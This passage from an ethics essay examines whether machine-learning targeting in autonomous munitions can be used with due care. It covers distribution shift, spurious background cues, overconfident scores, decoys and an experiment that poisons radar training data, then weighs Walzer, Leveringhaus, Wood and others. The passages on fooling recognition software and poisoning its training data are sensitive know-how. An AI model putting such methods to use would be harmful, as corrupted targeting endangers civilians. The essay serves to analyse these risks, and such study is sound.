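Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and what it meets in use. Training adjusts the weights until they fit the training images, but does little to constrain the scores for images unlike them. Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift, which would affect the munition as follows:

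- In a covariate shift, the images change, so p(*x*) is different. The developers trained the classifier on daylight pictures and the munition flies at night.
- In a label shift, the proportions p(*y*) change, while each kind of object looks the same as before. The trials used equal numbers of tanks and trucks, but nearly everything on the road is a truck.
- In a concept shift, the images stay the same but their correct labels, p(*y*|*x*), change. A rescue service starts to evacuate villagers in old armoured carriers.

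Label shift can be dangerous even if the classifier works as well as it did in the trials. Suppose it recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes two trucks in a thousand for tanks. A trial with a thousand of each would produce 900 correct matches and two false ones, which looks excellent. On a road that carries two tanks for every thousand trucks, it would produce on average 1.8 correct matches and two false ones. More than half of the vehicles it classed as tanks would be trucks.

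*SULAND v2* (2026) measures how unfamiliar images affect software that finds surface landmines in colour pictures from drones and ground robots. The researchers scored each detector once on images like those in its training set and once on images from different conditions. Their main measure, mAP@50, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

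Every detector did worse on the shifted images. The most robust detector's score fell from 0.880 to 0.799, though it hardly changed on a stricter version of the measure (0.631 to 0.623). Most of the fast detectors' scores fell considerably more. Older results for detecting people are worse. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that the performance of two well-known detectors fell by 30% and 50% when researchers moved them from ground-level to aerial photographs.

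Nobody can convert these figures into trucks struck per thousand, because the measure combines missed objects with false alarms. But scores fell by such different amounts between detectors that it is hard to rely on a good score from familiar conditions. To learn the munition's error rate over wet autumn fields, its developers would need labelled pictures of such fields.

### The wrong cues

Training reinforces any pattern that helps a network tell the labelled classes apart, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the target. Suppose the developers photographed tanks on muddy tracks at an army range and trucks on tarmac. The network may learn to associate mud with tanks more easily than it learns the shape of a turret. The images held back for testing come from the same range, so the network labels those correctly too, and the test doesn't reveal the problem. In use, the network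 could then mistake a grain truck on a muddy farm track for a tank.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that two US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the experiments. One team trained a network on the backgrounds alone, without the vehicles, and it named the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time. Random guessing among the ten types would give about 10%. When another team removed the background from the images, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they hid the vehicle instead, it fell to 27%, so the background mattered almost as much as the target.

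Part of that fall may be due to distribution shift, since an image with no background is unlike anything in the training set. Swapping in a different background is a fairer test, and accuracy in the experiments that did this was 50–60%. That is better than 33%, but it would still be alarming in a weapon that had scored in the high nineties in trials.

### Confident mistakes

The munition attacks only if the score for armour reaches its threshold, which ought to filter out doubtful cases. The usual way of calculating scores weakens this safeguard. A network first produces a raw number *z* for each label. It then converts these numbers into scores that add up to one, with the formula

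score for label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Only the differences between the raw numbers affect the result. For a clear picture of a tank, the numbers for armoured vehicle, truck, bus and empty road might be 12, 9, 8 and 8, which gives armour a score of 0.92. An unfamiliar harvester might produce 4, 1, 0 and 0. Every number is much lower, but the differences are the same, so armour again scores 0.92. With a threshold of 0.90, the munition attacks the harvester.

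An army that watches the scores in the field to detect such trouble might see nothing wrong while the error rate rises. If the scores average 0.95, for example, it could assume that the classifier is right about 95% of the time. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines estimates of this kind for radar detectors, whose operators have no correct labels to check against once the equipment is in use. The paper finds mathematically that the estimates tend to exceed real performance under distribution shift, by an amount closely related to how much the mix of labels the detector assigns has changed.

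### Deliberate deception

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, the Russians put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft to confuse recognition software, according to an analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that both armies also use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. The CSIS study, which relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, lists such decoys among the main problems for recognition software, but also reports that the software can detect targets under disguises that fool people. The software may be fooled by some decoys and not by others.

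Camouflage mostly makes a weapon miss tanks, which is bad for the attacker but not for civilians. But if the attacker responds by lowering the threshold for identifying a tank, or by retraining the network to accept odd-looking ones, the weapon may also mistake more trucks for tanks and endanger civilians. The enemy keeps looking for whatever works, so last month's error rate may be a poor guide to this month's.

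An enemy with access to the training data could interfere much earlier. In an experiment with eight classes of MSTAR vehicle, *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) added speckle to the background of each training image, in a pattern that varied by vehicle type. It left the vehicles untouched, which made the change less obvious. The model learned to rely heavily on the speckle, and its accuracy on clean images dropped significantly. The same kind of model had reached 99.05% without tampering. A developer who tested the tampered model only on tampered images would probably have missed the problem.

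### Updates and other machines

The munition's weights stay fixed in flight, but an army at war will want to change them between flights. CSIS says recognition software in Ukraine needs continuous updates from the battlefield. The developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound, need about a week to record enough examples of a new weapon, and then they update all the sensors remotely.

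Such speed is useful, but each update creates a slightly different classifier that may be worse at identifying trucks, so the old trial results no longer fully apply. Cummings notes that armed forces are not open about performance problems, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. A weapon that kept learning in flight would be even harder to assess, because nobody could have tested the version that made the strike.

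Interactions with other machines add uncertainty. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions, both among a weapon's own components and between autonomous systems, that can produce feedback loops. They think these may be more likely in systems that use machine learning. For example, two munitions might share sightings, each programmed to accept a lower score when the other has reported armour nearby. If one mistakes a truck for a tank and reports it, the other may accept the next truck in the convoy at the lower threshold, and its report then makes the first munition's next mistake more likely. Both might have performed well when tested separately. When the machines belong to rivals, as with the underwater drones of States A and B, neither side can inspect the other's software.

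In half of the self-driving crashes that Cummings counts, another vehicle rear-ended a car that had braked for something that was not there. Among human drivers, only about 30% of crashes are rear-end collisions. Such braking might do no harm on an empty road, but in traffic other drivers do not expect it.

### Looking inside the network

Engineers can read every weight in the classifier and learn very little, because no single weight represents a turret or a grain trailer. This opacity makes the causes of mistakes harder to find, though it does not cause mistakes by itself. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the "black box" nature of AI among the technical risks of military use, alongside poor and biased data.

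Engineers do have some tools, such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's result. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* describes an earlier MSTAR experiment in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy. They found that the network depended on the background for six of the ten vehicle types, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed. But Grad-CAM doesn't show what the network computes from the highlighted pixels, and someone has to think of examining the right images.

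Opacity also matters after a strike. Investigators could feed the final frame back into the munition's software and get 0.92 again, yet not know whether the mud, the pipe or a shadow had produced that score. They might edit the picture piece by piece to find out. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating at all if nobody can explain its outcome. The pattern of results probably matters more to the people on the road than any explanation. But an explanation helps engineers judge where that pattern will stop holding, and helps investigators judge whether the people responsible could have anticipated the error.

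### What older weapons share

Cummings reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules written by hand. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises treaties and policies for not distinguishing these weapons from newer ones built on modern AI. Weapons with hand-written rules are considerably easier to predict. In a gun like the Phalanx, engineers choose the conditions under which it fires, such as an object's speed and course. The software does not learn from training data, so an enemy cannot corrupt that data, the software cannot learn to rely on a misleading background, and retraining cannot change the rules unnoticed. After an error, engineers can usually trace which condition the object met. Conroy cites ship-defence guns of this kind as evidence that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within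 a narrow range of behaviour.

Older weapons that follow hand-written rules share most of the other causes of unpredictability. Their rules also fail in conditions that engineers did not foresee. For example, a rule about fast objects approaching a ship could match a friendly jet. An enemy can also imitate a simple signature, so a decoy transmitter might draw in a Harpy. Both old and new weapons can interact badly with other machines, and a large enough program becomes hard to follow even when people wrote every line. Overconfident scores need not arise, because a rule can be either met or not met, but engineers may still have set a limit badly. The main advantage of the older weapons is that far fewer kinds of object can trigger them.

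### What wars have shown so far

Public evidence from the battlefield is thin, and sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are in use. Dawes (2021), in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*, recounts a UN report that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020. In Ukraine, both sides have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves, but McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. But Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that the V2U, a Russian drone Ukrainian forces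 intercepted in October 2025, selects targets independently, and that a newer drone, the Geran-4, detects and strikes them on its own.

The most quoted performance figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Much of that gain comes from resisting jamming and needing less pilot skill. The figures rest on interviews, and success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. In the practice CSIS describes, a person still decides what to attack, so the rate measures how often a drone reaches the chosen target. It does not show how often recognition software would choose a civilian vehicle by mistake.

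ZIR, a Ukrainian company in the CSIS study, sells a kit that reportedly locks on to targets from a kilometre away and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. ZIR says its software can identify civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as tanks, but the crucial figure would be how often it confuses them.

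The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In a demonstration, percentages appeared above vehicles on a screen, lower for distant vehicles and up to 90% for some close ones. These look like classifier scores, not measured accuracy. A Ukrainian drone officer told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on footage of Russian tanks. The officer gave no rate and did not report attacks on the wrong targets.

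The evidence from Gaza has a similar gap. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited Habsora, a system that proposes targets to people, with greatly increasing the number of sites the army could attack, but this increase doesn't show how accurate the proposals were.

No public figures show how often recognition software in any of these wars has led a drone to strike the wrong person or vehicle. One reason is secrecy. Another is that a one-way drone destroys its camera when it strikes, so a hit on a grain truck could be recorded as a destroyed tank unless someone received the drone's last images or later examined the wreck.

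## Does unpredictability make due care impossible?

Some philosophers conclude that nobody can take due care with a weapon this hard to predict. Their idea of due care comes from just war theory, the ethics of when people may fight and what they may do in a war.

### Double effect and Walzer's addition

Almost every war kills civilians, so a theory that permits some wars has to explain how soldiers may launch attacks they know will kill civilians. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm a person intends from harm they only foresee. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, illustrates it with two bombers. One bombs civilians to scare the enemy into surrendering, and the other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. The first bomber's plan works only if civilians die, while the second's would work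 just as well if all the neighbours were away. On a Kantian view, the first bomber treats people merely as a means and the second does not.

Without further conditions, the doctrine is rather permissive. A bomber could satisfy it while causing deaths that he sincerely regrets but could have prevented by choosing a different hour or route. The American political theorist Michael Walzer addressed this problem in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In Leveringhaus's summary, Walzer allows soldiers to harm non-combatants only if they foresee the harm without intending it, do not use it as a means, keep it proportionate to the good they achieve, and take due care. Taking due care means aiming to reduce the foreseen harm as well as to hit the target, and accepting some burden to do so.

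Walzer took an example from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. When Richards's unit was clearing a village, the safest method was to throw a bomb into each cellar before looking inside. But villagers were sheltering in some of the cellars, so the soldiers shouted down first, although this warned any Germans inside. At one cellar, they were about to pull the pins when a young woman answered.

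Walzer thought soldiers must accept risk up to roughly the point where more would doom the mission or make losses too heavy for it to be repeated, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state need not endanger its soldiers to protect the neighbours of terrorists in territory it does not control. Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care as if those neighbours were their fellow citizens. The difference is large in practice. Leveringhaus recalls that NATO crews in the Kosovo war bombed from 15,000 feet without ever seeing their targets. Flying lower would have let them see more but exposed them to more fire. On Margalit and Walzer's view, NATO should have asked whether it would have bombed from that height if the villages below had been its own.

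Making this moral demand a legal one is also controversial. *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?* calls the moral value of such a legal duty ambivalent. One worry is that frightened soldiers under fire can hardly work out which precautions an observer would later consider sufficient. That worry applies less to a commander who launches a munition from a safe distance, and hardly at all to developers who spent years building it.

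### When no soldier is at risk

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can go closer and wait longer before it attacks. If they are right, Walzer's principle should require more care from the commander in the farmland than from Richards, because the same precaution no longer endangers anyone's life. The munition could fly lower for a second look, even if the enemy sometimes shot it down.

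Taking care still requires money and time, and it means missing some targets. Suppose that raising the munition's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 halves its errors, from two in a thousand trucks to one in a thousand, but also reduces the share of tanks it recognises from 90% to 80%. If forty trucks pass, the chance of striking one falls from about 8% to 4%. But more tanks get through, and the next day they may fire on the commander's own infantry. The dispute about how much risk soldiers should bear for civilians therefore remains even when the weapon has no crew.

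Unpredictability could undermine due care even when everyone involved means well. Richards knew what shouting into a cellar would achieve, but a commander who does not know the munition's error rate at either threshold may want to spare the truck drivers and still be unable to tell whether the precaution is worthwhile, or whether it works at all.

### The argument from inherent unpredictability

Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue from unpredictability in "Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2022). Wood, who takes the opposing side in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), summarises them as concluding that autonomous weapons will be inherently unpredictable and so cannot count as discriminate weapons. Wood adds that they mean weapons with some form of learning, or other capabilities that eventually make them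 unpredictable to their users.

Wood's summary does not give the steps in between. Taddeo supplied some of the reasoning in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). The argument might run as follows, with the first two premises taken from that evidence and the third reconstructed, since the conclusion needs something like it:

1. People can predict what an AI weapon will do only to a limited degree, because of how the software works, because its surroundings may surprise them and because an enemy may interfere.
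2. This limit is intrinsic to the technology, so better knowledge of the system will not remove it.
3. To attack with distinction and due care, people must be able to foresee what their weapon will strike.
4. Therefore, nobody can attack with distinction and due care using such a weapon.

The first premise is well supported. The second is true of individual strikes but much less clearly true of error rates. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that formal proofs dating back to the 1950s limit how far artificial systems can be predicted. One such proof, by the mathematician Henry Rice, shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can still study one particular program. The munition's classifier always finishes its calculation and returns scores,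 so its developers can find its error rate on any set of labelled images by running it. The difficulty is obtaining images that resemble the ones it will encounter in use.

The third premise is ambiguous. If it means that people must foresee each strike, it rules out most weapons that armies have fired from a distance. It is much more plausible if it means that people must foresee how often the weapon errs and in what conditions. But the argument then needs a stronger second premise, that nobody can ever know this well enough, and Taddeo's evidence to the Lords does not establish that.

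In the later paper, which Taddeo also co-wrote, Blanchard and colleagues do not seem to rely on the bolder premise. They place predictability on a spectrum and doubt that any army would deploy a completely unpredictable weapon, but they say a highly unpredictable system with a negligible impact might be acceptable under certain conditions. They also note that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do. The munition, for instance, has one warhead, so it cannot destroy a whole convoy of grain trucks however badly its classifier performs. Blanchard and colleagues treat unpredictability as one risk factor among several and do not claim that it rules out every use.

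Taddeo remains stricter about lethal weapons. According to Modern Diplomacy's 2026 review of Taddeo's book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), Taddeo argues that accepting responsibility for unintended outcomes cannot make lethal autonomous weapons permissible, because that would be gambling with human lives. But anyone who attacks near civilians gambles with their lives to some extent, even in attacks that Walzer permits. A weapon that uses machine learning seems worse mainly when the people who launch it do not know how likely it is to harm civilians.

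### Leveringhaus on recklessness

Leveringhaus reaches a more limited conclusion, that unpredictability about which enemy soldier a weapon will hit is not the problem. When a mortar crew fires toward enemy positions, nobody can say which soldier will die, but this does not make the attack wrong. Leveringhaus argues that it is no worse for a machine to determine which enemy soldier it hits.

Autonomous weapons can harm civilians in ways that nobody intended or specifically foresaw, and just war theorists have studied such harm less than foreseen harm. People who launch an autonomous weapon know that it is likely to do something unforeseen, even if they cannot say what. For example, an autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. Leveringhaus concludes that deploying such weapons is reckless, with few exceptions, such as deployment in extremely remote environments.

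This objection is stronger than the argument from inherent unpredictability in one respect, because it requires showing only that people who launch are disregarding a serious risk they know about, not that care is impossible. On this view, "we could not have predicted that error" is also a poor excuse for striking a harvester, because the munition's users knew that some such error was likely.

Leveringhaus also suggests that precision weapons may have encouraged recklessness, because armed forces trust them enough to use them in places, such as crowded cities, where accidents are bound to happen. Something similar may be happening with autonomy. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces have generally kept autonomous weapons away from civilians but have begun to loosen the limits on where and against what they use them. The trend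 is therefore toward the kind of use that Leveringhaus condemns, although much of the existing use is close to the kind that Leveringhaus would excuse.

The objection falls short because calling a weapon unpredictable does not establish how large the risk is. Leveringhaus asks whether anyone can guarantee that an autonomous tank will not run over a civilian. Nobody can guarantee that of a human driver either. Leveringhaus anticipates this reply and gives three answers: autonomous weapons are not direct replacements for soldiers, they were unlikely to outperform people using the technology available in 2022, and a fully armed system can do far more damage than one soldier. The first answer matters less for a munition that targets only vehicles. The second is about performance, so it has to be retested as the technology changes. The third may well not apply to one munition with one warhead,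 which may do less damage than a human gun crew, but that comparison does not cover an army that launches thousands of them.

### Wood's reply

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the critics misunderstand distinction. The law places obligations on people, not on their equipment. The people who drop a bomb must tell a barracks from a hospital, because the bomb cannot. Wood accepts that the law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. But most autonomous weapons, even crude ones, can be directed at one in some places, so a commander should ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. The less predictable it is, the fewer missions will qualify. Wood's earlier *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) likewise treats reliability as a guide to particular uses, not as grounds for a blanket verdict.

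Wood also stresses that attackers who follow the rules on precautions and proportionality may strike a military target even when they know civilians will die.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, including cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. The headquarters is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the headquarters and pose a small risk to the people next door, or send in an autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms well but weapons only moderately well. It is likely to kill three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful and even required, since attackers must choose the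 means that does less harm to civilians.

One objection is that the cases differ because the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, while the drone singles out the cleaner and shoots. Wood replies by asking who broke the rule, and when. The commander aimed at the headquarters in both cases. Because the drone is not an agent, it does not carry out its own attack. After launch it only executes a process, as a shell follows its path.

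This is a good reply to the claim that a weapon is unlawful if it ever mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The drone attack also passes the test of double effect, because it would succeed just as well if the cleaners had gone home. But the example has two features that the farm road case lacks.

In the building case, the commander hardly needs the drone's error rate. The bomb would kill everyone inside, so a drone that reliably stays in the building cannot do worse, even if it shoots every civilian it meets. For the munition over the road, the alternatives might be a drone with a human operator or waiting until the trucks have gone, and an unknown error rate could make the munition far worse than either.

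The other is that the cleaners are inside the military target, while the grain truck may be kilometres from the nearest tank. The commander clearly directed the drone at the headquarters, but it is harder to say what the commander directed the munition at when it dives on a lone truck.

Wood's shorter example of anti-tank weapons is closer. Some of these may attack heavy construction vehicles by mistake. Wood thinks an army may still use them among such vehicles if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the danger to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. But Wood expects combatants to know what their system does poorly, which civilian objects it may attack, and in which situations. They have a duty to choose the autonomous weapon only if it is reliable and they "can make reasonable and defensible assessments" of what will follow. Blanchard,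 Taddeo and Leveringhaus doubt that anyone can meet this demanding requirement for a learned weapon in unfamiliar conditions, so they disagree with Wood more about how much users can know than about ethics.

Wood sets Blanchard and Taddeo's argument aside in a note because they define autonomous weapons more narrowly, as systems that inherently have some form of learning or another capability that makes them unpredictable. This seems too quick, because the definition Taddeo and Blanchard published in 2022, which the later paper quotes, makes the ability to change its own rules optional, as something such a system "may also" have. At a minimum, the system must be able to change its internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's intervention. The munition arguably does this when it switches from searching to diving. Wood's reading has some basis, since Taddeo told the Lords that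 learning and adaptive behaviour are what make these weapons so problematic. But the argument from unpredictability also has to be answered for weapons with fixed weights.

Elsewhere in the article, Wood makes the better argument that probabilistic software makes a weapon harder to predict but not totally unpredictable. People can limit what it might do through its engagement parameters, design and warhead.

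Even if Wood is right about the law, Walzer may demand more than the law does. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that the laws of war are not enough to settle whether armies should use autonomous weapons. A commander might satisfy every legal rule while accepting an 8% chance of hitting a truck, and still owe it to the drivers to send the munition on a lower pass and risk losing it.

### The comparison with artillery

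Leveringhaus and Wood compare autonomous weapons with artillery. Gunners know how shells scatter because armies fire many test rounds and publish the results in firing tables. The tables include the probable error in range. Half of the shells land within that distance of the average point of impact, short of it or beyond it.

Suppose a gun has a probable error of 30 metres and a farmhouse stands 120 metres beyond the target. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, about 0.35% of shells will overshoot by at least 120 metres. If the crew fires twenty shells, the chance of at least one such overshoot is 1 − 0.9965²⁰, or about 7%. If the farmhouse is only 60 metres beyond the target, the chance of a shell going at least that far is about 9% for each shell and 84% for at least one in twenty. A commander could reasonably fire in the first case but would need an extraordinary reason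 to fire in the second.

These chances are very close to the munition's 8% in summer conditions and possible 87% in a wet autumn. But the gunner can measure the distance to the farmhouse and knows which situation applies, while the munition's commander does not. Artillery therefore shows only that people who know the pattern of strikes can take due care without foreseeing each one.

Shells mostly land near the aim point, so distance protects civilians. It doesn't protect them from a classifier's mistakes, which depend on how things look to its camera. A truck four kilometres from the nearest tank is in as much danger as one beside it, if it is inside the search area. Gunners can also correct for wind and propellant temperature because they know how these affect a shell, but nobody has a comparable formula for how mud affects a classifier.

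Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5* also notes that a soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, but weapons that learn will be less interchangeable because each may have learned something different. The munition is an exception because its weights are fixed. All copies run identical software and are probably more alike than any two gun barrels, so developers can measure one copy and apply the result to the rest, at least until the next update.

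Defenders of autonomous weapons could object that artillery is not fully measured either. A firing table describes the gun but not the observer who chose the target. If the observer mistakes refugees for soldiers, the shells may land exactly where the crew intended and kill the wrong people, and no table records how often that happens. Defenders could therefore ask why software should need a known error rate when nobody demands one for observers.

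This point has some merit, and armies probably should study how often their observers are wrong. But software is much easier to test. Engineers can run a classifier through ten thousand recorded scenes overnight, and the result holds for every copy. An observer would need weeks to get through as many scenes, would grow tired, and might behave differently under fire. If due care requires whatever precautions are feasible, it requires armies to test the software more thoroughly than they test observers.

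### Is it careless to act on an unmeasured risk?

A risk that nobody has measured may still be small. A driver who skips a brake inspection is careless to drive past a school, even if the brakes turn out to work, but might do nothing wrong by driving slowly around an empty airfield.

Similarly, a commander who has good evidence that there are no civilians in a stretch of desert does not need to know how often the munition mistakes trucks for tanks. The commander does need to know this over the farm road, and the developers could estimate it by filming two hundred trucks on similar roads in wet autumn weather. Suppose the true error rate is either two in a thousand or fifty in a thousand. They should expect fewer than one mistake in the first case and ten in the second. If they treat two mistakes or fewer as a sign of the lower rate, they have less than a 1% chance of picking the wrong rate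 in either case. A real trial would have to be larger, because real weapons are not limited to two possible error rates, but the commander would learn something important even from this one. In Learned Hand's terms, the burden B is a few days of filming, which is tiny compared with the lives at stake.

The quality of the evidence also matters. Blanchard and colleagues' framework for assessing risk includes "background knowledge", meaning how robust the information behind a probability is. Suppose two reports both give an error rate of two in a thousand, but one is based on trials on the same roads last week and the other on trials at a test range in summer. A commander who treated them as equally reliable would not be taking due care.

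The law's usual way of judging commanders could discourage such trials. Under the Rendulic Rule, which Wood cites and which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, commanders should be judged only on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood uses the rule to explain why a soldier clearing a trench has to notice that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while the pilot of a fast aircraft may not have to. The rule is fair to individuals, but if only the information a commander already has counts as "available", an army that runs fewer trials gives its commanders a better excuse. A duty to measure first would remove that advantage, because the army could have obtained the information even if the commander could not.

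Such a duty would put the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapon. Leveringhaus also puts it on the technologists who promise that accidents will become rarer. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that different sides should bear the burden on different issues, and that advocates of a ban have not yet met theirs. That division seems sensible. Someone who wants to ban every autonomous weapon because it is unpredictable should have to show that no feasible measurement would be good enough, while an army that wants to launch one over a farm road should have to show that its own measurement is good enough.

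An emergency may leave no time to measure. Suppose enemy tanks are about to overrun a town and the munition is the only weapon within range. Wood notes that a very large military advantage can justify more harm to civilians, citing the bridge at Remagen, which the Allies needed for their advance into Germany in 1945. A commander who launched the munition on a poor estimate in such a case might not be careless, but the army might still be at fault for issuing a weapon it had never tested in those conditions.

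A duty to measure first is a good answer to the objection about unknown error rates, but only a partial answer to the one about surprises. Developers may leave out harvesters if they choose every test picture themselves. If they instead film whatever passes on real farm roads, harvesters will appear about as often as they do in use, even if nobody thought to include them. This would catch common surprises but probably miss rare ones.

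A trial also cannot cover what an enemy does afterwards. Taddeo suggested to the Lords that armies run a copy of a deployed system under controlled conditions and raise an alert when the two start to behave differently. Taddeo acknowledged that for some weapons the alert would come too late for the one already launched, but it could still help with the next. The duty to measure must therefore last as long as the weapon is in use. If the army lowers the threshold to catch disguised tanks, and a commander keeps launching over the farm road before anyone has measured the new error rate, the commander is again taking an unknown risk with the drivers' lives.

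## How reliable must a weapon be, and compared with what?

Whether the munition's error rate is low enough depends on the benchmark. Mistakenly hitting two trucks in a thousand might be an improvement if soldiers in the same position would hit ten, but inexcusable if the army has another weapon that would hit none. Writers on autonomous weapons have proposed four benchmarks: a human soldier doing the same task, the best alternative weapon, a fixed maximum risk, and a risk as low as reasonably practicable.

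### A human soldier

Simpson and Müller (2015) write in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the roboticist Ronald Arkin would accept robots in war as long as fewer people died than with human soldiers. The philosopher Erich Riesen asks for less in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA). He requires only that an autonomous weapon comply with the laws of war as well, on average, as weapons whose targets are chosen by a person, such as remotely piloted drones. He thinks such a weapon would be worth using even if it spared no extra civilians, because it would protect the army's own soldiers from death, trauma and guilt. But under this standard, an army could stop improving its weapons once they matched the human average, even when a cheap improvement would save more civilians.

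People misidentify targets. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because the crew thought they were preventing an attack.

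That half, though, is the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not the rate at which soldiers misidentify people. Working out that rate would also require counting the times soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire, which armies have little reason to record. Friendly-fire statistics have the same problem, because the share of deaths from friendly fire depends on how many soldiers the enemy killed as well as on how many mistakes there were. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* attributes 35 of 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire, and about 11% of 115 in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003.

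The figures also depend on who counts. Hathaway and Khan examined American records of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Misidentification played a part in only 4% of the cases of civilian harm that the military accepted as credible, but it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites The New York Times visited.

Experiments have measured how often people wrongly shoot someone who is unarmed. In *Examining cognition in action* (2025), Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues gave US Army soldiers replica rifles and showed them life-size pictures of people for one second each. Twenty-five of the people were pointing a weapon and five were unarmed. The soldiers fired at the unarmed people 29% of the time in one study and 22% in another. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017) reports a rate of about 40% in a similar task, whether or not the soldiers were mentally tired.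 *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (2021) found that, in a test with live role players, six of 24 participants shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively and two shot one who was passive.

Even in a simulator, the rate at which people fire at someone harmless depends on which scenes researchers count. Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024), in *Heart rate of fire*, tested 18 adults on video scenes from a Marine Corps trainer. Participants fired at someone harmless in 74 scenes, which is 18% of the 409 scenes that included a harmless person, but 25% of the 297 of those scenes in which the participant fired at all.

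None of these rates is a suitable benchmark for the munition. At 22%, a soldier watching forty grain trucks pass would shoot at about nine of them, which no competent crew with a clear view would do. The soldiers in the simulator had one second to decide, and five in every six figures were legitimate targets, so they got used to firing. Someone watching a farm road has longer to look and expects mostly trucks.

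Humans have no single error rate, because people can become more or less ready to shoot, much as engineers can adjust the munition's threshold. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024) found that military personnel were more ready to shoot when the images were less clear, so they correctly chose to shoot more enemies but also mistakenly chose to shoot more friends.

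Equipment and procedures also affect how often soldiers hit the wrong people. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 people played infantry soldiers in a simulation. They shot fewer friendly soldiers when they had a rifle-mounted device that recognised them or a hand-held display of their positions. When the display lagged by ten seconds, they shot more of them, even if they knew about the lag. In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force changed its procedures from 2009, for example by studying normal civilian activity before an operation. CNA found that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions.

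An army could therefore make its munition look good by comparing it with rushed, poorly equipped soldiers. A fair comparison would use well-trained people with the best aids the army can give them and as much time as the mission allows.

### The best alternative weapon

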